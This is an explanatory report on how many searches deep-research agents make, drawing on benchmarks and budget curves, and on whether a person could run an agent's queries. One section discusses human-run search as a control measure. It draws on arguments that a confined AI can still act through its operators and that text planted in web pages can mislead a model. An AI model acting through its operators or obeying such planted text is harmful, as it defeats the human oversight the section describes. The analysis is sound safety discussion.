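# How many searches deep-research agents chain together, and whether a person could run them instead

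## Deep-research agents and the alternative of a person running the searches

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches and reads the web in a loop, choosing each step itself, until it answers a question. In earlier systems, a program usually searched once, then gave the model the documents it found and asked for an answer. An agent reads the first results, works out what is still missing and writes another query, sometimes repeating this dozens of times. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) contrasts this repeated planning and reflection with the older single round of retrieval.

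In human-run search, an AI suggests the queries, and a person runs them and gives it the results. Whether this could replace a deep-research agent depends on how many searches a question takes, how much each search relies on earlier results, and what the person's time costs.

### How the loop works

An agent consists of a language model and some ordinary software around it. The model can only produce text, which includes reasoning and requests for tools in a format the software recognises. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Researchers call this loop ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". In *LoHoSearch*, a set of hard search questions, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each model two tools, one that sends keywords to a search engine such as Google and one that fetches web pages from addresses the model supplies. *QREF* (2026),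 a paper on refining search queries, uses two agents that each run in a ReAct loop.

Suppose an agent is asked for the birthplace of the engineer who designed the oldest lighthouse still standing on Varnholm, an invented island. The agent might proceed like this.

| Turn | What the agent does and finds | Search calls | Tool calls | Had to wait for an earlier result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "oldest lighthouse Varnholm" and "Varnholm lighthouses history" together; finds two towers, North Ness (1838) and Skarrow Point (1841) | 2 | 2 | No |
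| 2 | Opens a page about North Ness; reads that a storm destroyed the tower in 1902 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Searches for "Skarrow Point lighthouse engineer"; finds the name Edda Marrick | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Searches for "Edda Marrick born" and "Edda Marrick obituary" together; both results give the town of Tolby | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Total | Answers "Tolby" | 5 | 6 | 3 turns |

A search call is one query sent to a search engine or document index, and this agent made five. A tool call is any single action, such as searching, opening a page or running code, and the agent made six. A turn is one cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result. The agent took four turns, fewer than its search calls, because it twice batched two queries, sending both before reading the results of either. The sequential depth is the number of turns that had to wait for the result of an earlier one, which is three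 here because only the first turn didn't have to wait.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its turns. Its browsing budget is the limit on what it may use for one question, measured in turns, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With a budget of 30 turns, the agent above would have left 26 unused, so a budget alone is a poor measure of how much searching took place.

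The agent stops searching when it judges the evidence sufficient or when the budget runs out, and it can misjudge and stop too early or too late. Zhao and colleagues tried adding a separate module to check whether the findings meet every condition in the question before the agent answers. In the Varnholm example, this check would have to cover the lighthouse's age and survival as well as the birthplace, and an agent that skipped turn 2 would have looked for the wrong engineer.

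### Human-run search

The model only writes requests, which software carries out, so a person could replace the software without any new kind of model. For the Varnholm question, the person would receive four requests in turn: two queries, a page to open, one query, and two more queries. After each request, the model can't continue until the person returns the results.

The search results a person must bring back to the model are longer than the queries. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, each search call returned five results, each cut to the first 512 tokens of the document, for a total of roughly 2,000 words per query. A person can copy this much in a few seconds if the search page allows it. Trimming the results first gives the model less text to process, but the person then takes over part of the job of judging what is relevant.

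One reason to accept the trouble of running the searches by hand is that the person sees each query before it goes out and can reword it or refuse to send it. A query can reveal a client's name, a medical complaint or an unpublished idea to the search engine's operator. Another reason is that the AI has no direct contact with the web. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that internet access greatly expands what an AI could bring about. They point to what human hackers have done, and to the fact that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

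Having a person run the searches offers only limited protection. Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still act through its operators. A person who sends every query without reading it adds little protection, and text planted in a web page to mislead the model will work just as well when a person pastes it in.

### The dispute over tools and agents

The idea of leaving action to people predates today's language models. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* as a criticism of that institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have, but a tool shows the user the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps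 is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to take another. Karnofsky thought that a highly intelligent AI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI as an agent.

Some of Karnofsky's critics had objected that a tool must gather data to score the options, and that gathering data is an action. The answer amounts to an early description of human-run search. The tool treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it can "transparently output why and how it suggests collecting more data". People review the proposal, and once experience has shown that a step works as intended, they can let the AI skip its review.

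However, Karnofsky concedes in a parenthesis that the tool might have a safe, predetermined set of simple actions for collecting data, "such as using Google's API", the interface through which programs send queries to Google. On that reading, an agent that can only search may still count as a tool, and having a person run the searches is a precaution for the early period.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that tools will lose to agents on cost and on intelligence. The cost argument starts from Amdahl's law, which holds that as some steps of a process get faster, the slowest step comes to dominate the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the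 moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the human players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a similar commercial explanation, that laboratories build agents because their users want them.

The argument about intelligence bears more closely on search. Branwen holds that data points differ greatly in how much they can teach ("You need the right data, not more data"), so a system that chooses which information to gather will learn more from less, while a tool AI can only offer its best guess from the data set it happens to have. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. The machine-learning counterpart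 is active learning, in which the learner requests the example it expects to learn most from. On a toy problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For instance, locating a cut-off point on a line to one part in a thousand takes something like a thousand random examples, but only about ten if each new example halves the remaining interval. Branwen includes querying a search engine among such ways of choosing data.

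The argument about intelligence is the weaker of the two against human-run search, because it concerns systems whose data someone else has fixed. An AI that suggests one query, reads the results and then suggests the next is still choosing its own data, and in principle it could make the same searches as an agent in the same order. Its training need not make it a worse searcher either. Chen and colleagues mention models that learned to search through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), and a person could run such a model's queries as well as any other's.

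Running the searches by hand still takes effort, though, and a person unwilling to sit through forty rounds will ask for ten queries at once. That brings back the other argument, because the AI must then write the tenth query without having seen the results of the first. Branwen expects this fixed design to lose.

Bengio and colleagues side with Karnofsky but propose a different design, called "Scientist AI". It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain observed data, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability of an answer to a question. It would pursue no goals. In research, the AI would keep a range of competing theories and propose experiments likely to tell them apart. People would perform or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

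In this scheme, a good experiment has high information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about which theory is right, or H(T) − E[H(T | y)]. Here T is the true theory, y is the result of the experiment, H is the uncertainty in bits, and E is an average over the results one expects. A search can be scored in the same way. Suppose that after turn 1 on Varnholm the two towers are equally likely to be the oldest one standing, which is one bit of uncertainty. The information gain is one bit for a page certain to show which tower is older and zero for a page that would read the same in either case.

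So people can take the actions while the AI decides what is worth finding out. But Bengio and colleagues would probably still regard ordinary human-run search as agentic. They want each question to go to a fresh instance of the AI, with no memory of earlier ones, and they warn that someone could "feed the AI's own outputs and new observations back into the next query" and so turn it into an agent. A person running searches does much the same each time they paste in a result. In their analysis, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system. Putting a person between the model and the web narrows the affordances but doesn't reduce the goal-directedness that a chat model usually acquires in training.

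### Three premises to test

None of these texts settles how well an AI would do if a person ran its searches. Branwen's position, applied to web research, comes down to three premises that one can check:

1. Hard questions take many searches.
2. Most of these searches depend on the results of earlier ones.
3. A person cannot run them at an acceptable cost.

If all three hold, an AI that only suggests queries cannot replace a deep-research agent on hard questions. If the first fails, the person has little to do. If only the second fails, the person may have a lot to do but can do it in one sitting, from a list. The third depends on the other two, and also on wages, how long the user can wait and what the answer is worth. For example, a lawyer with a case at stake may accept an afternoon of searching that would be unreasonable for settling a bet.

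Many searches do not imply a long chain. Zhao and colleagues separate the number of steps that lead to an answer from two other sources of difficulty, which are how many candidates fit each condition and how many conditions must hold together. An agent with thirty candidates to rule out will run many searches, but it could perhaps check most of the candidates in parallel. They also think most questions in existing benchmarks need only a few retrieval steps, although the agent they studied made 35 tool calls on average in its correct BrowseComp trajectories. An agent can take far more steps than the shortest route to an answer requires, because it does not know that route in advance.

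The structure of the questions gives mixed initial evidence on the second premise. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, has 160 multi-hop questions, whose clues form a chain, and 140 parallel-branching questions, whose clues an agent can follow separately. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes all 900 tasks in another benchmark, DeepSearchQA, as chains in which later discoveries depend on earlier steps. Both papers describe how people designed the questions, but an agent has some freedom in how it answers them. On Varnholm, the agent could have looked up the engineers of both towers in turn 2, while opening the page on North Ness. That would have taken one more search call but one fewer turn.

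### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks, or sets of test questions with known answers, can help quantify these premises. One is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are short, hard to find and easy to check. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how the question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact met them all. They then made sure that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the strong models of the time failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder.

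This method selects for the first premise. BrowseComp can show how much agents search on questions that people wrote to resist quick searches, but not how often such questions come up at work. The questions are hard for people too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The annotators thought up their own queries, so this figure doesn't measure how well people would do running queries supplied to them. Zhao and colleagues report that models' scores rose from 30% to over 90% in barely ten months. *LiveBrowseComp* also questions whether agents are searching for answers or checking what they already know. If an agent is only confirming an answer it remembers, the number of searches it runs is a poor guide to how many the question needs.

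BrowseComp runs on the live web, which changes from week to week, and relies on search engines whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen and colleagues built, replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and keeps 830 of the questions. To find the evidence, they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages supporting each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence and 137 more because they could not retrieve every page. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours on the remaining 1,005, checking that the documents supported every clue and were sufficient for the whole answer, and marking as "gold" those that contain the answer itself. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 2.9 gold ones.

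The other documents in the collection are distractors. To gather them, Chen and colleagues had a model break each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and kept the results. Because the collection is fixed and the relevant documents are marked, a researcher can change only the model or only the search engine, count the search calls, and see which evidence the agent found. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents with feedback, gives this control as the reason for preferring the collection to live search.

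The original collection of a hundred thousand documents is still very small compared with the web. *CORE* (2026), a paper on managing the text that agents accumulate, tests agents on all 830 questions with that collection, and on the questions that carry over to a variant with more than 553 million documents. The answer key also has faults. *FineVerify* (2026), which introduces a method for checking answers condition by condition, reports ten errors in a subset of 200 questions. Some questions had more than one correct answer.

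The third benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, comes from the investment firm HSG and covers the Chinese-language internet. A standard release has 100 questions written by experts. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, lists classical literature, Tang dynasty contracts and the melting points of metals among the topics. In *Introducing xbench*, HSG promises regular updates because the questions in any public test eventually leak and models learn the answers. DeepSearch-2510, published in October 2025, also has 100 questions, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Chance matters more with so few questions. A score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, compared with 1.7 points on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

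## Counting the searches a question takes

Published figures for how much an agent does on one question range from under ten to over 4,000, partly because people treat four different quantities as one. Suppose a developer allows an agent up to 150 tool calls per question and gives it five questions. The agent makes 10, 14, 20, 56 and 100 calls, and gets only the first three answers right. The maximum allowed is 150 calls, the longest run the developer can advertise is 100, the average is 40, and the median in correct runs is 14. A person taking over the agent's searches would expect very different amounts of work depending on which figure they saw.

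The browsing budget is the maximum an agent is allowed to use. The research agent MiroThinker has a budget of 600 calls, whereas the average of 80.1 turns for another agent, IterResearch, measures actual use. The longest run shows that a model can continue for that long without losing track of the task, but not how often it needs to. For someone with many questions, the average multiplied by the number of questions estimates the total. The median is a better guide to a single typical question, because a few very long runs can raise the average. Figures for correct runs leave out the work behind wrong answers, which a person running the searches would also have to do, since nobody knows beforehand which runs will fail.

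### Searches, tool calls and turns

Most totals count all tool calls, not just searches. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on the same 100 tasks with the same five web tools, allowing one action per round. The models averaged 26.7 rounds per task, and 15.3 of those (57%) were searches. The share ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79% for GPT-6-Luna-Pro, so no single rate converts tool calls into searches.

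A tool call can also contain more than one search. The search tool that Zhao and colleagues gave their agents accepts up to five queries at once, and the tool for opening pages accepts up to three addresses. An agent that made 60 tool calls, half of them searches, could have sent 30 to 150 queries. The number of tool calls equals the number of queries only when an agent has only a search tool and sends one query per call. *DeepStress* (2026), a study of how search agents handle poor documents, used a search-only setup and could treat tool calls as queries.

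### Runs of hundreds and thousands of calls

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says in its announcement, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, that the model, released in November 2025, can make 200 to 300 sequential tool calls without human help. The tools included a code interpreter as well as search and web browsing, so the figure isn't a count of searches.

According to a footnote, the company limited its tests to 300 steps for search tasks and 120 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The top of the advertised range is the same as the limit on search tasks, where any run that needed more steps had to stop. Moonshot AI gives no average or median. The one example with a count, a doctoral-level mathematics problem, took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use. At launch, the ordinary chat service allowed fewer turns than the tests did.

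"Sequential" here means that the calls ran one after another. A call may not have needed the result of the one before it, so in a run of 300 sequential calls, the longest chain of dependent calls is at most 300 and may be much shorter.

The company's figures for 2026 are larger but describe a different arrangement. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, can split a task into parts and have a "swarm" of up to 300 sub-agents work on them at the same time. Moonshot AI's help page, *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, gives a total of over 4,000 tool calls per task, and its announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, describes 300 sub-agents working across 4,000 coordinated steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead reported that each sub-agent takes 4,000 steps, which would make 1.2 million in all. A shared total fits the company's wording better, and it averages about 13 steps per sub-agent.

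The swarm figure thus reflects breadth more than the length of any chain. Yet Moonshot AI estimates that a swarm, which has 300 sub-agents available, finishes only about 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This suggests that many steps still wait for others or that coordination takes much of the time. The Decoder also mentions single runs of more than 4,000 tool calls lasting over twelve hours, but these were programming jobs.

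Counts of searches alone are rarer. DR Tulu 2, another research agent, reportedly often needs hundreds of searches per run. On BrowseComp-Plus, the medians range from 14 to 33 searches.

### LoHoSearch

The clearest evidence of what makes a search long comes from LoHoSearch, a set of 544 questions that Zhao and colleagues released in June 2026. They thought that people who write questions by hand tend to choose familiar subjects with direct connections, so they had software assemble the questions from a graph of the English Wikipedia. The graph has about 7.6 million entities, each a Wikipedia page, and 265 million links between them.

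The questions combine the two sources of difficulty described earlier, many candidates for each clue and many conditions that must hold together. For a link from entity A to entity B, the set of candidates, called the search space, is

S(A → B) = {e : e has the same type as A, and e links to B}.

If the clue is that an album's page links to a certain producer, the search space is every album whose page links to that producer. The more of these albums there are, the more the agent may have to rule out.

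In 282 of the questions, the joint conditions take one of two forms, a tree. The answer connects to three hidden entities, each described only through one or two further clues. Every link must have more than three candidates. Any two of the three main links leave more than one possible answer, and all three leave exactly one. An agent might find fifty albums that fit the first link and forty that fit the second, with five on both lists, and would still have to check those five against the third. It also has to identify the hidden entities, and the links that describe each one fit more than one candidate even together.

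The answer to one such question is the album *The Best of No Angels*. The question describes it as an album with singles by a group formed on a television talent contest, a track by a songwriter who shares a name with the winner of an unnamed award, and tracks by a producer who studied social work. Social work is itself described only by its three classic methods.

The other 262 questions join up to ten entities in a network with loops, so an agent cannot split the problem into separate parts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that Zhao and colleagues used for most of their analysis, answered 8.01% of these questions correctly and 11.89% of the tree questions. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

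A language model turned each structure into a question with the names hidden. Zhao and colleagues then discarded questions that an agent using an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, could answer repeatedly, and had annotators review the rest. For 29.2% of the final questions, the annotators found no second valid answer but couldn't rule one out, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made an average of 61 tool calls in its correct runs on LoHoSearch, with a median of 59. On BrowseComp it averaged 35, with a median of 26. A minority of very long runs probably raises the BrowseComp average, while on LoHoSearch even a typical correct run is long.

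These figures cover only the questions the model solved, which were 58.84% of BrowseComp and 10.02% of LoHoSearch, and presumably among the easier ones. If failed runs were as long as correct ones, the model would make about 60 tool calls per correct answer on BrowseComp (35 ÷ 0.5884) and about 610 on LoHoSearch (61 ÷ 0.1002). Failed runs may well be longer, since an agent that hasn't found the answer may keep searching.

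GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 34.74%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 15.99%. Stronger models have appeared since, including the GPT-6 models that Liu and colleagues tested, so current agents would probably score higher.

Zhao and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each question 16 times independently. The chance of at least one correct answer rose from 9.3% with one attempt to 38.3% with sixteen. If every question had the same 9.3% chance of success on each attempt, the figure after sixteen would be 1 − (1 − 0.093)^16, or about 79%. The actual figure is much lower because the questions vary widely in difficulty. The model could solve some fairly often, but it failed all sixteen attempts on more than 60% of the questions.

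Sixteen runs of 61 calls each come to nearly a thousand calls, and the user still has to choose among the answers. The answer with the highest stated confidence was correct 24.6% of the time. Repeated attempts can help an automated agent, but few people would do that much searching by hand for a one-in-four chance of being right.

### Research tasks and commercial products

BrowseComp and LoHoSearch are hard by design, so tasks that resemble real requests are a better guide to everyday work. Liu and colleagues took 95 of their 100 tasks from three benchmarks of these more realistic tasks and wrote the other five. The 16 models' averages ranged from 9.5 to 22 searches per task.

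The count depended on the agent as well as the task. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest score and made the fewest searches. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored almost the same, at 54.4 and 53.9, but averaged 13.75 and 21.99 searches. In *DeepStress*, agents using GPT models searched far more at high reasoning effort than at low, and generally searched more when the researchers made the documents worse. A figure such as "20 searches per question" therefore means little without the model, its settings and the quality of the search engine.

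In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) studied a more ordinary request, a cited report comparing Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. They ran an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent 18 times each and counted every query separately, even when one search contained several. The OpenAI agent sent 247 queries (13.7 per report), and the Anthropic agent sent 203 (11.3 per report).

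The Anthropic agent wrote its reports from the search results without opening any pages. A person could have supplied everything it read by running about eleven queries. The OpenAI agent also opened official documents and searched within them, so a person standing in for its tools would have had to do more than run queries. This was one task comparing two well-documented companies, and a comparison of two obscure firms might take longer.

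Commercial research products may search considerably more. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a guide for software developers, estimates about 80 search queries for a typical request that needs moderate analysis. It estimates up to about 160 for Deep Research Max, a more thorough version, on work such as extensive checks on a company. Google provides these numbers to help customers predict their bills, and they aren't measured averages.

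Google estimates that the agent processes about 250,000 input tokens in total over the 80 searches. If each search added only 1,000 tokens, and the model reread everything so far before sending the next query, it would process over three million. Presumably the agent sends many queries together, or drops much of the text as it goes.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted both the tool calls and the turns their agents took to write reports for the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench, half in Chinese and half in English. The least active agent averaged 6.05 calls in 2.21 turns, and the most active averaged 39.23 calls in 9.40 turns. A person carrying out the most active agent's calls would have returned results to the model nine or ten times, with the results of about four calls each time.

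Lv and colleagues limited the agents to ten turns of up to five calls each during training. The most active agent came so close to ten turns that the limit may have lowered its average.

The table labels the main figures by type. All are per question or task.

| Agent and task | Figure | Type of figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, search benchmarks | 300 | Permitted maximum | Steps with any tool | Moonshot AI |
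| Report-writing agents, in training | 50 | Permitted maximum | All tool calls | Lv and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 200–300 | Longest run, developer's statement | All tool calls | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.6 swarm | Over 4,000 | Largest run, developer's statement | All tool calls, by up to 300 sub-agents | Moonshot AI |
| Gemini Deep Research, typical request | About 80 | Developer's estimate of use | Searches | Google |
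| Gemini Deep Research Max, demanding request | Up to about 160 | Developer's estimate of use | Searches | Google |
| 16 models, realistic web tasks | 9.5–22 | Average used | Searches | Liu and colleagues |
| Two agents, company comparison | 11.3 and 13.7 | Average used | Searches | Sharma and Suchdev |
| Report-writing agents, DeepResearch Bench | 6–39 | Average used | All tool calls | Lv and colleagues |
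| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BrowseComp | 35 | Average in correct runs | All tool calls | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BrowseComp | 26 | Median in correct runs | All tool calls | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LoHoSearch | 61 | Average in correct runs | All tool calls | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LoHoSearch | 59 | Median in correct runs | All tool calls | Zhao and colleagues |

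### How far the benchmarks represent ordinary requests

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how often people ask for long research. To choose the benchmark's topics, the paper collected 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model judged that 44,019 of them, or 46%, called for several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report. That share depends on how generously the model applied the definition, and it covers only people who had already chosen a chatbot that could search.

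The largest public record of agents' own searches comes from DeepResearchGym, a free search service for research agents that covers two fixed snapshots of the web. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that the service received between June and December 2025. They grouped these into 3.97 million sessions, each meant to represent one research task, with an average of about 3.6 queries per session.

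Nearly half the sessions (47.77%) had a single query, and 90% of the others had ten or fewer. In older logs of people using web search engines, sessions averaged 1.7 queries, and 77.6% had only one. By this measure, agents search more than people, but far less than they do on BrowseComp.

Sessions with more than ten queries make up only about 5% of all sessions but, judging from the published averages, contain roughly a third of the queries. A person who took over an agent's searches would find most tasks short but spend much of their time on a few long ones.

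Some queries add little. Ning and colleagues labelled the change from each query to the next in a sample of sessions, and in 32% of cases the new query nearly duplicated the old one. In those cases, the two sets of results overlapped by 78% on average. Rewording a failed query can be sensible, but a person who saw the same pages again might stop sooner.

Ning and colleagues' method of dividing the log may also make sessions look too short. A trained classifier compared each new query with the latest one in every open session and started a new session if none seemed to belong to the same task. Sessions also ended after a ten-minute gap. In the Varnholm example, the agent searches for "Skarrow Point lighthouse engineer" and then "Edda Marrick born". Only someone who had read the search results would know that Marrick was the engineer, so the classifier could easily split this task in two. Chains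 in which each query depends on an earlier result seem most prone to this error. The classifier matched 94% of the held-out test labels, but another language model had assigned those labels from the query texts alone.

A more serious doubt concerns who sent the requests. In a sample of a million queries, fewer than 0.4% closely resembled questions from four well-known benchmarks, which Ning and colleagues take as a sign of varied, open-ended use, but BrowseComp was not among the four. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later filtered the same log to simulate how websites compete for agents' attention. It kept only clients that were active on at least three days and averaged no more than 50 sessions per active day. This left 87 of 556 clients and 9,771 of 14.37 million requests (less than 0.1%).

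Almost all the traffic therefore came from clients that searched in bulk or appeared only briefly. Guo and colleagues also matched some requests to two research datasets, MS MARCO Web Search and Researchy. Much of the log probably comes from researchers training and testing agents on prepared questions. The sessions left after filtering averaged 2.6 queries. That may be closer to ordinary use, but these sessions come from fewer than a hundred clients of a service built for research.

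The log also doesn't record whether an agent found the answer. A session with one query could come from an easy question, an agent that gave up, or part of a task whose other searches went to a different search engine. The realistic tasks and the product estimates are better evidence for someone planning to run the searches by hand, because each count covers a complete task. They suggest between ten and eighty searches for an ordinary research request, and often far fewer for a simple factual one.

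## Reading how accuracy changes with the browsing budget

Researchers can test how much extra searching helps an agent by running it on the same questions with larger and larger browsing budgets and plotting accuracy against the budget. Search counts alone don't measure this. The resulting budget curve can suggest how many correct answers a person would miss by stopping after, say, thirty rounds. Interpreting it requires knowing what the budget limits, how much of it the agent uses, and how the researchers score a run that reaches the limit.

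### What the curve adds up

Suppose an agent has four questions. With no limit on turns, it would answer three correctly, after 5, 20 and 60 turns, and one wrongly, after 30. The table shows its results under four different limits.

| Cap on turns | Correct | Wrong | Stopped by the cap | Accuracy | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25% | 8.75 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 23.75 |
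| 160 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 28.75 |
| 640 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 28.75 |

Researchers usually count a run that ends without an answer as wrong. With a cap of 10 turns, every answer this agent gave was correct, but its accuracy was only 25% because the other runs ended without an answer. A larger cap helps by letting unfinished runs finish. It doesn't help with the question that the agent answers wrongly after 30 turns, because the agent ends that run itself.

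If the agent behaves the same way whatever the cap, its accuracy is a running total:

A(B) = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(B)

A(B) is the accuracy with a cap of B turns, and p(t) is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly on turn t. The curve of A(B) is steepest at the lengths where most correct runs end. It reaches half its final height at the median length of a correct run, so a study that reports this median and the final accuracy also gives a point on the curve. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.84% of BrowseComp correctly, with a median of 26 tool calls in the correct runs. A cap of 26 calls would therefore have given about 29% accuracy.

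The running total is only approximate when the agent knows its budget, because it may hurry. It also fails when the software requires an answer at the cap, because some forced answers will be right.

Researchers often double the cap on turns at each step and plot it on a logarithmic axis, so the step from 2 turns to 4 looks as wide as the step from 1,024 to 2,048. A straight line on such a chart means that each doubling adds the same amount of accuracy, so each gain takes twice as many extra turns as the one before. That may be acceptable when software runs the searches, but not when a person pastes in the results by hand.

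### IterResearch, from 2 turns to 2,048

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, tested an unusually wide range of caps. Most agents keep every search result in the text that the model reads, so a long run eventually overfills the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. IterResearch instead rebuilds a small workspace on every turn:

sₜ = (q, Mₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

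The workspace s at turn t holds the question q, a running report M, the agent's last action a and the result r of that action. A turn then has three steps:

1. The model reads the workspace, reasons about it, writes an updated report Mₜ₊₁ and chooses the next action aₜ.
2. The software carries out the action and obtains the result rₜ.
3. The software builds the next workspace, sₜ₊₁ = (q, Mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ), and discards everything else.

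In the Varnholm example, the agent would begin turn 4 with the question, a report noting that a storm destroyed North Ness in 1902, and the search that produced the name Edda Marrick. It would no longer have the page about North Ness and would have to reopen it to check any detail missing from the report.

This design keeps the text within 40,000 tokens however long the run, and clearing out old results also improves accuracy. The workspace contains no count of turns, which matters more for reading the curve. At turn 10, the model's input doesn't show whether the limit is 32 turns or 2,048, so the running total should describe this agent well.

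Chen, Qiao and colleagues ran the agent on 200 BrowseComp questions and raised the cap from 2 turns to 2,048. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, with the steepest gains between caps of 16 and 128 turns. The average number of turns used followed much the same path, rising quickly over that range and then levelling off. At the largest cap, the agent used only 80.1 turns on average, about 4% of its allowance.

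That average limits how many runs can have been extremely long. If 4% of the runs had lasted 2,048 turns, they alone would have brought the average to about 80. So at most about 4% of runs reached the final cap, and at least 46% of questions ended in failure before it, which means a larger budget would not have helped with them. In most of these, the agent presumably stopped because it confidently gave a wrong answer.

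The abstract of *IterResearch* gives different figures for the experiment, a rise from 3.5% to 42.5%. An appendix repeats the 42.5% and adds that accuracy was 15.2% with a cap of 32. With 200 questions, each is worth half a percentage point, so a single pass could produce 3.5%, 5.5% or 42.5%, but not 50.1% or 15.2%. At least some of the figures are therefore probably averages over several passes. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the team repeated the experiment and updated the numbers in only one part of the paper, but this is a guess.

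Going from 2 turns to 2,048 takes ten doublings. The average gain per doubling is (50.1 − 5.5) ÷ 10, or about 4.5 percentage points, and the abstract's figures give 3.9. Both averages are misleading because the gains are concentrated in the middle of the range, as the next table shows. It uses the lower set of figures and adds the agent's main BrowseComp score of 37.3%, achieved with a cap of 256. That score comes from the full benchmark rather than the 200 questions, so the last two rows are rough.

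| Cap raised | Accuracy | Gain per doubling | Extra turns allowed per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 3.5% to 15.2% | 2.9 points | 2.6 |
| 32 to 256 | 15.2% to 37.3% | 7.4 points | 10 |
| 256 to 2,048 | 37.3% to 42.5% | 1.7 points | 345 |

A figure of 4.5 points per doubling understates the gain from 32 turns to 64 and greatly overstates the gain from 1,024 to 2,048. The right-hand column shows that the earliest turns added the most points per turn allowed, even though the curve looks flatter there on a logarithmic axis.

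By the same figures, a person who stopped after 32 turns would get about 36% of the correct answers this agent eventually found (15.2 ÷ 42.5). The median correct run was therefore longer than 32 turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer and stronger model, would have reached about 29% accuracy with 26 tool calls, roughly double IterResearch's accuracy at a similar cap. A budget curve applies only to the agent it was measured on, and a better model can reach the same accuracy with far fewer searches.

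### DeepMiner and DeepDive

*Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) plots the BrowseComp accuracy of DeepMiner, a 32-billion-parameter agent, against the number of tool calls allowed. Accuracy rose steadily and reached 33.5% at 100 calls, the highest cap tested. At a cap of about 60 calls, DeepMiner passed the 30.0% published for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model about twenty times larger. DeepSeek's score came from a separate test with its own budget, so the comparison does not show which model would do better with 60 calls.

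DeepMiner's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 33.5% between 60 and 100 calls, a rough slope of 4.7 points per doubling based on those two figures. Accuracy was still rising at the last measurement, so the data don't show where extra calls stop helping.

Tang and colleagues also found that the context window can limit the number of turns before the official cap does. With a window of 32,000 tokens, an agent that keeps all its results runs out of room after 10 to 15 turns. Even with a window of 128,000 tokens, most of the open model gpt-oss-120b's failures in their BrowseComp tests came when the window was full. The model had often detected that it hadn't found the answer and was trying to continue. Raising the official cap from 50 turns to 100 would have done little for such an agent. DeepMiner avoids the problem by dropping older results, which lets it continue for almost 100 turns in 32,000 tokens.

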